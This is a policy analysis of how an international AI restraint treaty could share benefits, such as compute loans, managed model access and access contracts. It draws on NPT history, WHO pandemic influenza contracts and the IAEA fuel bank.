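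North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1993 after inspectors caught it breaking the rules, suspended the withdrawal that June, and completed it in January 2003, as Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. A government can accept a treaty's benefits while preparing to break its rules, so high membership is weak evidence of compliance.

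#### India's exemption in 2008

India eventually got civilian nuclear trade without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2008, after strong American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 safeguards rule, which had kept the country out of most nuclear commerce. India could then buy uranium and reactors from abroad while keeping its weapons, and it signed cooperation agreements with the United States, France, Canada and others.

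In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. India was also trading restraint for access, but on much easier terms than the NPT's. Countries such as Brazil had to place all their nuclear material under safeguards to get similar access.

India's exemption made NPT membership less valuable for everyone else. Once an outsider can buy the same goods, those goods no longer count towards B, and members may wonder why they accepted stricter terms. Pakistan soon wanted the same treatment. Supporters could fairly argue that the exemption did not lose the NPT a potential member, because no offer of reactors would have persuaded India to disarm. It also brought more of India's reactors under inspection.

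No state left the NPT because of India's exemption, and few could expect to get the same treatment, since India offered a huge market and was a useful partner for the United States against China. Members of an AI regime could be tempted to grant a similar exemption if a large country refused to sign but wanted to buy chips. The regime's drafters could decide in advance what benefits a country would get for partial restraint, and offer those terms to every outsider. Otherwise the largest buyers will probably negotiate exemptions of their own.

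### How many states an AI regime would need

Whether these problems matter for AI depends partly on how many states must join. One view is that a few would be enough, as long as the most advanced AI depends on chips that few companies can make. Robichaud, for example, thinks computing power is the most likely choke point for AI.

On this view, negotiators should concentrate on the United States, China, the places that make chips and chip-making equipment, and the countries with the largest data centres. Free riding is less of a problem in such a small group. The United States and China might each stop only if the other did, which would make S large for both. The regime could survive without offering benefits to other countries, and the reasons to offer them would be fairness or goodwill.

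The leaks in the American chip controls suggest that the group would have to be somewhat larger. A regime that depends on chips also needs the countries that chips pass through and those that host foreign customers, which might mean a few dozen states.

Those who want nearly universal membership expect the choke point to weaken. MIRI's paper cites a threefold fall each year in the computing needed to train a given model. If that continues, a model that takes sixteen H100 chips two years to train today would take the same chips about nine days four years from now. A regulator would then have to watch universities and medium-sized companies as well as giant data centres, in almost every country.

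Published weights would make this even harder. The regime could fail if a developer in any non-member state, including one that had seemed too unimportant to invite, released the weights of a dangerous model.

The narrow group's defenders can reasonably argue that small developers would still be behind if the regime lets its members keep improving their models under supervision. A model that becomes cheap in four years will no longer be the most advanced, and the leading states could use better systems to defend themselves. This argument is much weaker for a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would stop the leaders at a fixed limit that outsiders could reach and then pass. A strict cap therefore needs wider membership than a system of audits, unless the members also stop progress in training methods.

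A regime can add members over time. Robichaud notes that NPT membership grew from 46 to 91 states by 1975 and that the treaty's controls took decades to become strong. An AI agreement could start with the states that matter most and add others as the technology spreads.

But waiting could lead states to demand larger benefits for joining. A country without large data centres gives up little today by accepting a cap, and losing access to foreign chips would be a serious penalty. If training later needs much less computing power, so that its own companies could build advanced models on a few old chips, the country would give up more by accepting the cap and have less reason to fear the penalty. Peru or Kenya might therefore accept a modest benefit in 2027 but demand a much larger one in 2032. However, suppliers have the least reason to offer benefits in 2027, because neither country could yet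 build anything that worries them.

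## Choosing what to share without spreading the danger

A benefit that persuades a country to join an AI regime may also help it break the rules. Donated chips, for example, can run a hospital's software or train a banned model. Before offering anything, a supplier has to weigh its value to the recipient, its cost, the risk of misuse and the chance of taking it back. The two sides will disagree about the last of these, because the recipient cannot safely rely on a benefit that the supplier can easily withdraw.

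### What a supplier could offer

The ratings below are rough judgments for a country that has some engineers but few data centres.

| Benefit | Value to the recipient | Cost to the supplier | Risk of misuse | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, with enough electricity, data and staff | High | High, because the owner chooses the use | Low |
| Hours on monitored computers | High for research, lower for building an industry | Moderate to high | Moderate, and falls with good monitoring | High |
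| Managed access to models | High for public services and businesses | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | High |
| Open weights | High, with enough hardware | Low once the model exists, apart from lost sales | High if the model is dangerous | None |
| Money | High, because it can buy anything | High | Low, but hard to trace | High for future payments only |
| Training for people | Slow to appear, but lasting | Low to moderate | Low for most subjects | None once people have learned |
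| Seats in decisions | Influence over the rules | Little money, some control | Low | Low if a treaty guarantees the seat |

Few of these benefits are much use alone. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues note that AI developers need chips, data and skilled staff together, so a large gift of one may achieve little without the others. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go well beyond access, and expresses doubt that an international AI project would be an effective way to promote development. For some countries, the most useful offer may be power lines and fibre-optic cables, which also carry little risk of misuse.

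Under managed access, a supplier keeps the model on its own computers and approved users send requests over the internet. The supplier can offer an older model, or a narrow one for a single field such as crop disease. It can also filter answers, limit the number of requests and review the logs. Price may still keep users out. In early 2025, sending a million tokens (fragments of words) to one leading model and receiving a million back cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia, though prices were already falling fast. A company could charge less in poorer countries, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount.

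Open weights give the recipient the most security but leave the supplier with the least control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This argument is most convincing for models whose abilities are already widely available, since withholding them frustrates honest users and barely slows anyone else. It is less convincing for a model with a new and dangerous ability. A supplier could first offer managed access to such a model, and publish the weights only if experience and testing suggest that the danger is small.

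Money suits a government whose most urgent needs have nothing to do with AI, but Dennis and colleagues note that it may not give the country any part in developing the technology. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, asks AI companies to promise a share of their profits above a very high threshold. Companies would make this promise more readily before they earn such profits, but recipients would get nothing until a company's profits pass the threshold. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, along with "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data across borders.

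Training people is cheap by comparison, but they can leave the country afterwards. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. A training programme is therefore worth more to the recipient country if it also funds research jobs there.

Giving a country a say in decisions costs little money but can change who holds power. A country gains influence by helping to design safety tests, and it gains control over the supplier if it can veto the release of a model. Most suppliers would prefer to share benefits that don't change the balance of power. But a state that gives up its own advanced AI programme may insist on some control, because the supplier could otherwise keep the technology and stop sharing the benefits.

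Sharing some benefits also protects the giver. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit would endanger everyone's satellites. AI systems that detect disease outbreaks early could be shared for similar reasons. AI for cyber defence is harder to share safely, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can often find them for an attacker.

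### Fairness, development or the leader's advantage

Supporters of benefit sharing disagree about its purpose, which affects what they would put in a treaty. Dennis and colleagues identify three motives: economic development, a country's ability to shape its own technology, and the geopolitical aims of the leading states. They do not choose among these, but suggest starting low-risk projects such as digital infrastructure now and discussing more ambitious plans in an international forum.

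*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, puts fairness first. It defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The framework therefore makes access and restraint parts of the same policy, whereas many AI restraint proposals add benefits later as an inducement.

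A companion article, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposes a shared public infrastructure that would offer compute credits, open-weight models and datasets in many languages. It also recommends patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together on agreed terms. Patent pools helped spread life-saving medicines, but they would do less for AI if developers protect their most valuable methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

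On a strategic view, a leading state should share because it gets something in return. The United States might offer its allies monitored access to unreleased models if they agree to stop dangerous systems from spreading. It might even share defensive tools with a rival in exchange for a halt to risky development. This approach appeals to drafters because governments are more likely to keep paying for something that serves their own interests. But Wiaterek and Snoeij, who also worked on the Oxford framework, fear that a strategy designed around American interests would concentrate power further.

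Suppose a supplier has $30 million for a country with a weak electricity grid and two good computer science departments. If the aim is development, the money should probably go to the grid. If the aim is independence, the departments need their own computers and well-paid staff. A supplier that mainly wants influence would offer subscriptions to its own models, because subscriptions create customers and the supplier can easily cancel them.

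Conditions on shared technology can make it less useful to recipients. Dennis and colleagues describe technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, with restrictive intellectual property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs. An AI supplier could create a similar problem by requiring recipients to use its cloud service. Also, if the strategic approach gives the most to states that seem most likely to build dangerous AI, other states may start their own programmes to improve their bargaining position.

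One common objection to sharing is that moving chips away from leading developers could slow progress on the most advanced AI, as Dennis and colleagues note. This objection is weaker under a treaty that caps training, because the leaders would have computing power they could no longer use for larger models and would give up less by lending some of it.

### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

The main objection to any peaceful-uses clause is that civilian help can contribute to the banned activity. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Critics usually cite India as their first example.

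#### India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid. The United States supplied the heavy water it needed to operate, and the project became known as CIRUS. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required international inspections. The IAEA did not yet exist when Canada made the agreement.

CIRUS started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could make into fuel itself, and it produced plutonium well suited to weapons. India built a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, helped by methods the United States had declassified and by scientists who had trained abroad. The plant began work in the mid-1960s, so India had a source of bomb material before the NPT opened for signature. India never joined the treaty.

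In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied equipment for an explosion. India replied that it did not accept Canada's interpretation of their agreement. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description was self-serving, but the words "peaceful purposes" could be read to allow it. Article V of the NPT itself treated such explosions as a civilian benefit.

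Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the reactor, which India ran until 2010, or what Indian scientists had learned. The case shows how dangerous a durable gift can be when the agreement defines its permitted use vaguely and gives nobody the right to check how it is used. It is weaker evidence against Article IV, because India was outside the NPT and had not accepted the safeguards the treaty requires.

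#### What the statistical studies found

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was typical. Using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000, he compared the help countries received with their later decisions on weapons. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civilian projects provide knowledge and equipment that make a bomb seem cheaper and more achievable.

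In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used records of the IAEA's technical cooperation since the early 1970s to separate projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle from others, such as those in medicine and farming. Countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This finding is more useful to a drafter than a general warning about civilian help, because a radiotherapy machine and a uranium-processing project carry very different risks.

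Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes increase a state's technical ability to build weapons. But he argues that they also attract foreign attention, so other governments are more likely to discover secret weapons work. A country with power reactors also loses more from sanctions, because it may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

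| Study | Type of civilian activity | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Cooperation agreements between states | More weapons programmes among recipients |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation | More pursuit of weapons among recipients of fuel-cycle help |
| Miller | National nuclear power programmes | No significant increase in pursuit or acquisition |

All three results could be correct because the studies measured different things. A cooperation agreement can cover anything from student exchanges to a reactor, and it may come years before any power programme or never lead to one. The studies also share a weakness, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help. Some of the association in the first two may therefore reflect weapons ambitions leading to assistance. Statistical controls for security threats reduce this problem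 but don't remove it, since researchers cannot measure a secret intention.

Even a large relative increase in risk may lead to few additional weapons programmes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 countries has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and that civilian help triples this to 0.6 per cent. Over ten years, the expected number of new programmes rises from about two to six. Four more programmes would be a serious harm, but almost all recipients would still have used the help peacefully.

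This drawback also has to be weighed against any restraint the help secures. In other research, described earlier, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that NPT members were much less likely than similar non-members to pursue the bomb. A promise of civilian help may therefore reduce the number of states that want a weapon while making those that still do better able to build one.

Miller's two mechanisms are useful for judging AI benefits. A supplier that runs a model itself can detect misuse and cut off the user's access. It can do neither once the weights are published. Chips fall in between, since their owner may need replacements and software support but can keep using them for years after a dispute with the supplier.

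### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

Sharing could sometimes reduce danger even between rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a competition between two states, a leader and a laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

The model assumes that a state using a new technology gets private benefits but spreads the risks widely, which gives both rivals a reason to move faster than is safe. It also assumes that the leader has something to share besides the dangerous technology. The pact has to be self-enforcing because no court or police force can make either side keep it. Each side will keep it only while that is better than breaking it.

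A simplified calculation, which is not part of their model, shows why the timing of benefits matters. Suppose the laggard values each year's shared discoveries at 3 and could gain 10 by breaking the pact and racing, after which the leader would share nothing more. If the laggard counts each year at 80 per cent of the year before, the future discoveries are worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15, so it keeps the pact. If it doubts that the leader will keep sharing and counts each year at only 50 per cent, they are worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6, so it races. A single large gift at the start would not prevent this, because the laggard could take it and then race.

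Stafford and Trager find that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. A laggard that has almost caught up may be too tempted to overtake the leader. If the gap is very wide, the leader may see little danger from the laggard and have little reason to share.

Sharing could backfire if the knowledge also helps the laggard develop the technology it gave up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing that closes the gap might therefore make it less cautious. In nuclear technology, a leader could offer cancer treatment or crop research without bringing the recipient much closer to a bomb. AI's benefits are harder to separate from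 its dangers because a better training method may improve a medical model and a dangerous one equally. Finished medicines, weather forecasts and software repairs would be safer to share than the methods that produced them.

The nuclear studies and this model are compatible. Fuhrmann and the IAEA researchers examined what recipients did after receiving help, while Stafford and Trager asked when a promise of future help could persuade a rival to hold back. Together, their findings support benefits that arrive in regular instalments and contribute little to the banned activity.

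### Lending computing time instead of shipping chips

The training limits in the MIRI draft treaty show how much the form of a benefit can matter. Under the draft, a training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval and a run above 10²⁴ is banned. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. Chips rarely work at full speed throughout a training run, so a reasonable assumption is half of that, or 494.5 trillion. The training time in seconds is then

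total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 494.5 trillion)

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 64 | 4 days | 1 year |
| 1,024 | 5.5 hours | 23 days |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives times half as long because it assumes a less precise number format, in which the chips work about twice as fast.

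If a supplier gave a new member 1,024 chips, the gift would cost $32 million at the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, not counting the building or electricity. The recipient could use the chips for thousands of harmless jobs, but could also use them to reach the banned level in 23 days. The draft requires states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, so an owner that evaded the other monitoring could complete three runs of that size between updates.

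The supplier might instead give 16 chips to each of 64 universities. Each university would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, by which time its chips would be out of date. But if the government later gathered the chips in one place, it would have the original cluster. Sixteen chips is also the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, so inspectors might not notice the move at first.

#### How a loan would work

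If the supplier kept the same 1,024 chips in a monitored data centre, it could lend computing time to all 64 universities. Over a year the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for 1,600 training runs of 10²² FLOP. The operator could stop any run that reached its limit, and could cut off one user without affecting the others. If researchers found that smaller models were dangerous, the operator could lower the limit for every borrower on the same day, which nobody could do for chips already in 64 separate buildings.

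A limit on hours would not be enough, because one hundred runs of 10²² FLOP take the same total computing time as a single run of 10²⁴. Training a hundred small models would be within the draft's rules, but a user could also save one model at the end of each job and continue training it in the next. The operator would have to record how much computing had already gone into any model a user uploaded. Lenders would need to share these records, or a user could avoid the check by moving the model from one data centre to another.

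Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The operator has to distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model, which the draft does not limit. This creates a privacy problem for users such as hospitals. For larger training runs, the draft gives inspectors supervised access to the data and forbids them to take it off site. A lending scheme could adopt the same rule. For small jobs, the operator might need to see only how the chips are being used, not the patients' records.

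#### Where the computers should be

A borrower may object that a loan leaves the supplier in control. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the T7, the think-tank group that advises the G7, calls present access to AI "fragile and reversible". It recommends shared or jointly governed infrastructure, with binding rights of access. For example, a group of countries could own a regional data centre and employ local engineers while international inspectors monitored the chips. The engineers would gain experience running the centre, which they would not get if their countries rented computing time on another continent.

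The MIRI draft would let owners keep using their chips remotely after the chips move to a monitored facility. The remaining danger is that the host government might expel the inspectors and seize the facility. If it did, other states would have roughly three weeks before a training run on 1,024 chips reached the banned level, or roughly a year with 64 chips, as the table shows. A supplier could therefore allow small clusters in many countries and put large ones where a seizure is least likely.

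Future chips may be able to enforce limits themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes routine verification through logs that the chips generate automatically, supplemented by scheduled reviews. The MIRI paper cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal versions of such mechanisms, which could withstand secret tampering by a capable state. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce new chips or modify old ones. Until then, a supplier that wants to prevent a forbidden training run has to rely mainly on inspectors and on where it puts the chips.

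### Access to AI models for biology

A limit on computing power is a poor way to control AI models for biology, because a specialised model can be useful or dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one. Developers train these models on DNA or protein sequences, and researchers use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Developing countries want the models for vaccines and for diseases that foreign companies neglect, but the same models might help someone make a virus more harmful.

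In research from 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics. These viruses do not infect people, but a similar method applied to human viruses would be much more dangerous.

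The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, tried to reduce this danger by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. James Black and colleagues later partly restored this ability by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. Removing dangerous data therefore makes misuse harder, but it does not make published weights permanently safe.

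Many researchers do not need a model's weights. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, free for anyone to use. For a later version, AlphaFold 3, DeepMind offered an online service and gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them. A treaty could allow the same range of methods, with low-risk results open to everyone and stricter checks on users as the danger increases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has promoted managed access of this kind for biological AI tools.

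Suppose a vaccine institute in West Africa is working on Lassa fever, a viral disease that is common in the region. The institute could download predicted protein structures and use ordinary design tools without special permission. It might also want a model that predicts which mutations would let the virus escape a vaccine. Those predictions would help the institute choose a vaccine that keeps working, but they could also help an attacker. For this model, the supplier could approve the institute and named members of its staff, limit use to the Lassa project and keep a log of their requests.

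Such checks could easily exclude the people the benefit is meant to help. A large American university has a biosafety committee and staff who can complete an application, while a small public laboratory may have neither. If the supplier alone decides, it may also favour institutions it already knows. Regional health bodies could instead vet applicants using published criteria, and a treaty fund could pay to bring laboratories up to the required standard. The institute would also need a guarantee that the supplier will not use its requests to copy unpublished research.

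Managed access alone will not stop someone who uses a different model. A designer still has to turn a sequence into physical DNA, and many people order it from specialist companies. Some of these companies check orders for dangerous sequences, but not all do. A regime could ask members to require these checks in return for access to the more sensitive models. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, based in Geneva, already provides free screening software, so even a country with a small biotechnology industry could afford much of what the checks would require.

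Biological models differ legally from chips because Article X of the BWC already covers exchanges for peaceful biology. If a government blocks a foreign vaccine institute from using a biological model, it can expect the institute's government to invoke that article. The blocking government could answer that Article III forbids help with weapons, but its case would be stronger if it had first offered supervised access.

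## Writing a promise of access that will be kept

The institute working on Lassa fever can plan a five-year vaccine project around a foreign AI model only if it can count on access throughout. The treaty's drafters have to decide how binding the promise of access is, how much it covers, who pays, who rules on a refusal, and when a supplier may cut someone off. Negotiators in nuclear energy and public health have tried several answers, and some of their schemes have run long enough to have results.

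### A duty or a best effort

Governments like to promise their best efforts, as in the NPT's "fullest possible exchange", because it is hard to prove that they have fallen short. The World Health Organization obtained firmer promises for pandemic influenza through contracts with companies.

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Vaccine makers get the samples of new influenza viruses they need from a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, any outside organisation receiving a potentially pandemic virus from the network must sign a contract. The shipment includes a notice of this requirement, and a public online system records where each sample goes. Manufacturers promise vaccines, medicines, test kits, licences or training in return for the samples. Under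 WHO's 2011 model contract, unresolved disputes go to binding arbitration.

WHO has signed more than 100 of these contracts. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, they secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits. No influenza pandemic has yet tested them. In an emergency, a government might forbid a company to export any doses, even if the company wanted to honour its contract.

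Companies sign the contracts because they need something that WHO's network controls. An AI treaty body would need similar leverage. If developers needed its permission for large training runs, for example, it could make an access contract a condition of approval.

### A fixed share or whatever donors choose

The influenza contracts combine a fixed share with some choice. A maker of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two of six options. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. The other options cover antivirals and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages within a range of 5 to 20 per cent.

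If a company makes 20 million doses a month and picks both vaccine options at 10 per cent, then every month, from the first month on, WHO would receive 2 million free doses and could buy another 2 million cheaply. If the company had promised a total number of doses without a timetable, it could serve its richest customers first.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, would apply a similar idea to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to provide 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production and sell the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices, under binding contracts. Governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which they planned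 to finish by May 2026.

They missed that deadline and extended the talks on 1 May 2026. Later that month the World Health Assembly gave negotiators up to another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they were aiming for May 2027. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, the agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. The 20 per cent promise was therefore not binding on anyone in December 2026.

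Much of the dispute is about when a company has to sign a contract. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they get a pathogen or its genetic sequence. The paper blames the delay largely on rich countries' reluctance to accept this, though Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries. Namibia warned that if access is a duty and benefits are optional, governments "will have written inequity into international law".

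The drug industry wants more choice over what it commits to. *Delivering equitable access in pandemics* (2024), a statement from the industry's international federation, IFPMA, proposes that each company adopt commitments that suit its size and products, which contracts would then make binding. This is reasonable for a small research company with no factory. But if every company can choose, nobody knows the total amount committed until they have all chosen. Developing countries also have good reason to insist on early contracts, because a company that has already downloaded a pathogen's genetic sequence has little reason left to negotiate.

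An AI treaty could use the same link between the annex and the main text. If the training cap cannot take effect until the parties agree on benefits, suppliers can't secure restraint first and put off the benefits, as happened with Article V of the NPT. But a dispute over computing time could then delay a safety measure for years.

### Assessed or voluntary funding

Under assessed funding, each member owes a formula-based share of the budget, while under voluntary funding donors decide how much to give. Governments don't always pay their assessed dues, so a switch from compulsory to voluntary contributions, like the one in the BWC talks, may be less of a defeat for recipients than drafters often think.

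When a few states fund most of an agency's budget, one late payer can cause a large shortfall. The United States, for instance, is responsible for 22 per cent of the assessed budget of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). At the end of 2025 it owed $90.3 million plus €58.3 million, including debts from 2024 and earlier, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025). China, which has the second-largest share, owed nothing.

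Voluntary funding can be more dependable if donors give the money before it is needed. The IAEA paid for its nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan this way. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that others gave $100 million. Governments and the European Union met the condition by 2009. The Times of Central Asia puts total contributions at $150 million, enough to run the bank for an estimated twenty years. A donor that later loses interest therefore cannot close the bank by withholding money.

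WHO also collects yearly cash payments from manufacturers that use its influenza network. These have raised $350 million for preparedness in poorer countries and for emergencies. An AI treaty could charge developers for permits to do large training runs. That would raise nothing under a total ban, and a regulator that depended on permit fees might approve too many runs.

Uranium can be stored for many years, but AI chips soon become obsolete, so a drafter who wants a reserve for AI should probably set aside money and buy computing time when a country needs it.

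### Who decides when a supplier refuses

The fuel bank takes this decision away from suppliers. It holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen. The IAEA estimates that this could power a large city for three years. The agency owns the uranium, and the IAEA describes the route from request to delivery roughly as follows:

1. Exceptional circumstances interrupt the fuel supply of a country's nuclear power plant, and the country cannot buy replacement uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means.
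2. The country asks the IAEA for help. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agency's latest report must have found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board must not be considering any safeguards problem there.
3. The IAEA's Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria and keeps the board informed.
4. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.
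5. The plant sends the uranium by train to a facility that can turn it into fuel.

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the plant, that no country had asked for uranium since the bank opened in December 2019. The bank can still be useful as insurance, and the ordinary fuel market has worked well. But without any requests, nobody knows how quickly the bank would deliver. A country would also need someone to convert the uranium and make fuel for its particular reactor, and a hostile supplier could refuse to do either.

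#### Why some states distrusted fuel assurances

Many of the countries that fuel banks were meant to reassure disliked the idea. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Goodman recalls that some countries suspected an attempt to take away their rights. Rajaraman, in *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise*, adds the fear that a bank's owner could use fuel for political blackmail. Others had hoped for cheap fuel and found that the banks were only for emergencies.

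The IAEA's design answers the first two complaints fairly well. A country can use the bank without giving up enrichment, and no single supplier decides whether it gets fuel. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* notes that sceptical states on the IAEA's board also kept the entry conditions close to what the NPT already requires. However, the bank is too small to supply many countries at once. Rauf (2015) compares its three reactor reloads with the more than 380 that the market supplies each year.

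Suppliers nearly regained control of the bank's uranium through "flags", the nuclear trade's term for conditions that follow material after its sale. Rauf says some governments wanted the IAEA to ask for their consent before passing on uranium they had sold it. The agency's staff objected that this would defeat the purpose of the bank. AI chips raise a similar problem, because American export rules can apply to chips abroad. An international computing centre that used Nvidia chips would need a lasting waiver from the United States, which could otherwise overrule whoever ran the centre.

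### When a supplier may suspend access

A country loses its eligibility for the fuel bank as soon as the IAEA's board takes up a safeguards problem, before the board reaches a finding. Harvey thinks this is acceptable because the 35-member board could dismiss a false accusation by majority vote. But the accused country might run short of fuel while it waits. Suspension before a finding is still sensible when the danger is a bomb, so a deadline for the board's decision would improve the rule more than a higher standard of proof would.

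The deadline for AI should be short, since a supplier can cut off online access in seconds and a hospital may notice within minutes. A supplier could be allowed to suspend a suspicious user immediately, as long as a neutral official confirms or lifts the suspension within days. The suspension should also cover as few users as possible, so that a country's weather service doesn't lose access because a laboratory tried to train a banned model. A wider suspension makes sense only if the government took part or refuses to let inspectors investigate.

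The treaty should also specify how access resumes, which the NPT left open in Iran's case.

### Companies own the chips and the models

A government can promise computing time without owning any advanced chips. The companies that own the chips and models do not sign treaties and may prefer to sell to someone else. A supplier state has three main ways to keep its promise.

| Route | Who must provide access | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
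|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a company | The company | The company, unless someone pays it | The company needs a reason to sign, and its government can block delivery |
| Licence condition | The company, under its own country's law | The company and its other customers | A later government can drop the condition |
| Government purchase | The government | Taxpayers | The legislature may refuse the money, or sellers may have no spare capacity |

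Contracts worked for influenza because companies wanted the viruses. A contract also gives the treaty body a direct claim against the company. But a government can still block a willing company from delivering, as happened with Mythos.

Britain's "enrichment bond", which the IAEA's board approved in 2011, is a partial solution for nuclear fuel. A supplier government promises in advance to grant export licences if the IAEA certifies that the buyer meets the conditions. The promise covers both private and state-owned companies. Harvey points out that no court could punish a government for breaking it, but a refusal after the IAEA's approval would look purely political. The bond does not oblige a company to sell, so on its own it suits a market with plenty of willing sellers.

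A government could create the missing obligation through licence conditions, allowing a company to export chips or run a large data centre only if it reserves some capacity for treaty members. Similar conditions already benefit domestic buyers, as in the American rules on H200 sales to China. Companies would probably resist a condition that helps foreigners, especially if competitors elsewhere did not face it.

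Governments can buy access without compelling anyone, and they can buy it from foreign companies too. This is expensive during a shortage, which is also when poorer countries most need help. Governments can get better terms by asking for them before they hand over public money. Article 9 of the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO (2025) adopted, directs states to develop policies for including access terms, such as affordable prices, in publicly funded research contracts. A government that subsidises an AI data centre could similarly ask for a share of its computing time.

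The treaty can let each supplier state choose its own route, while making that state responsible for the result and forbidding it to block delivery. Purchase is then the fallback when a company refuses.

### Keeping the promise up to date

A promise tied to one chip or model loses value as better ones appear. WHO reviews its contracts with influenza manufacturers at least every four years, which would be too slow for AI.

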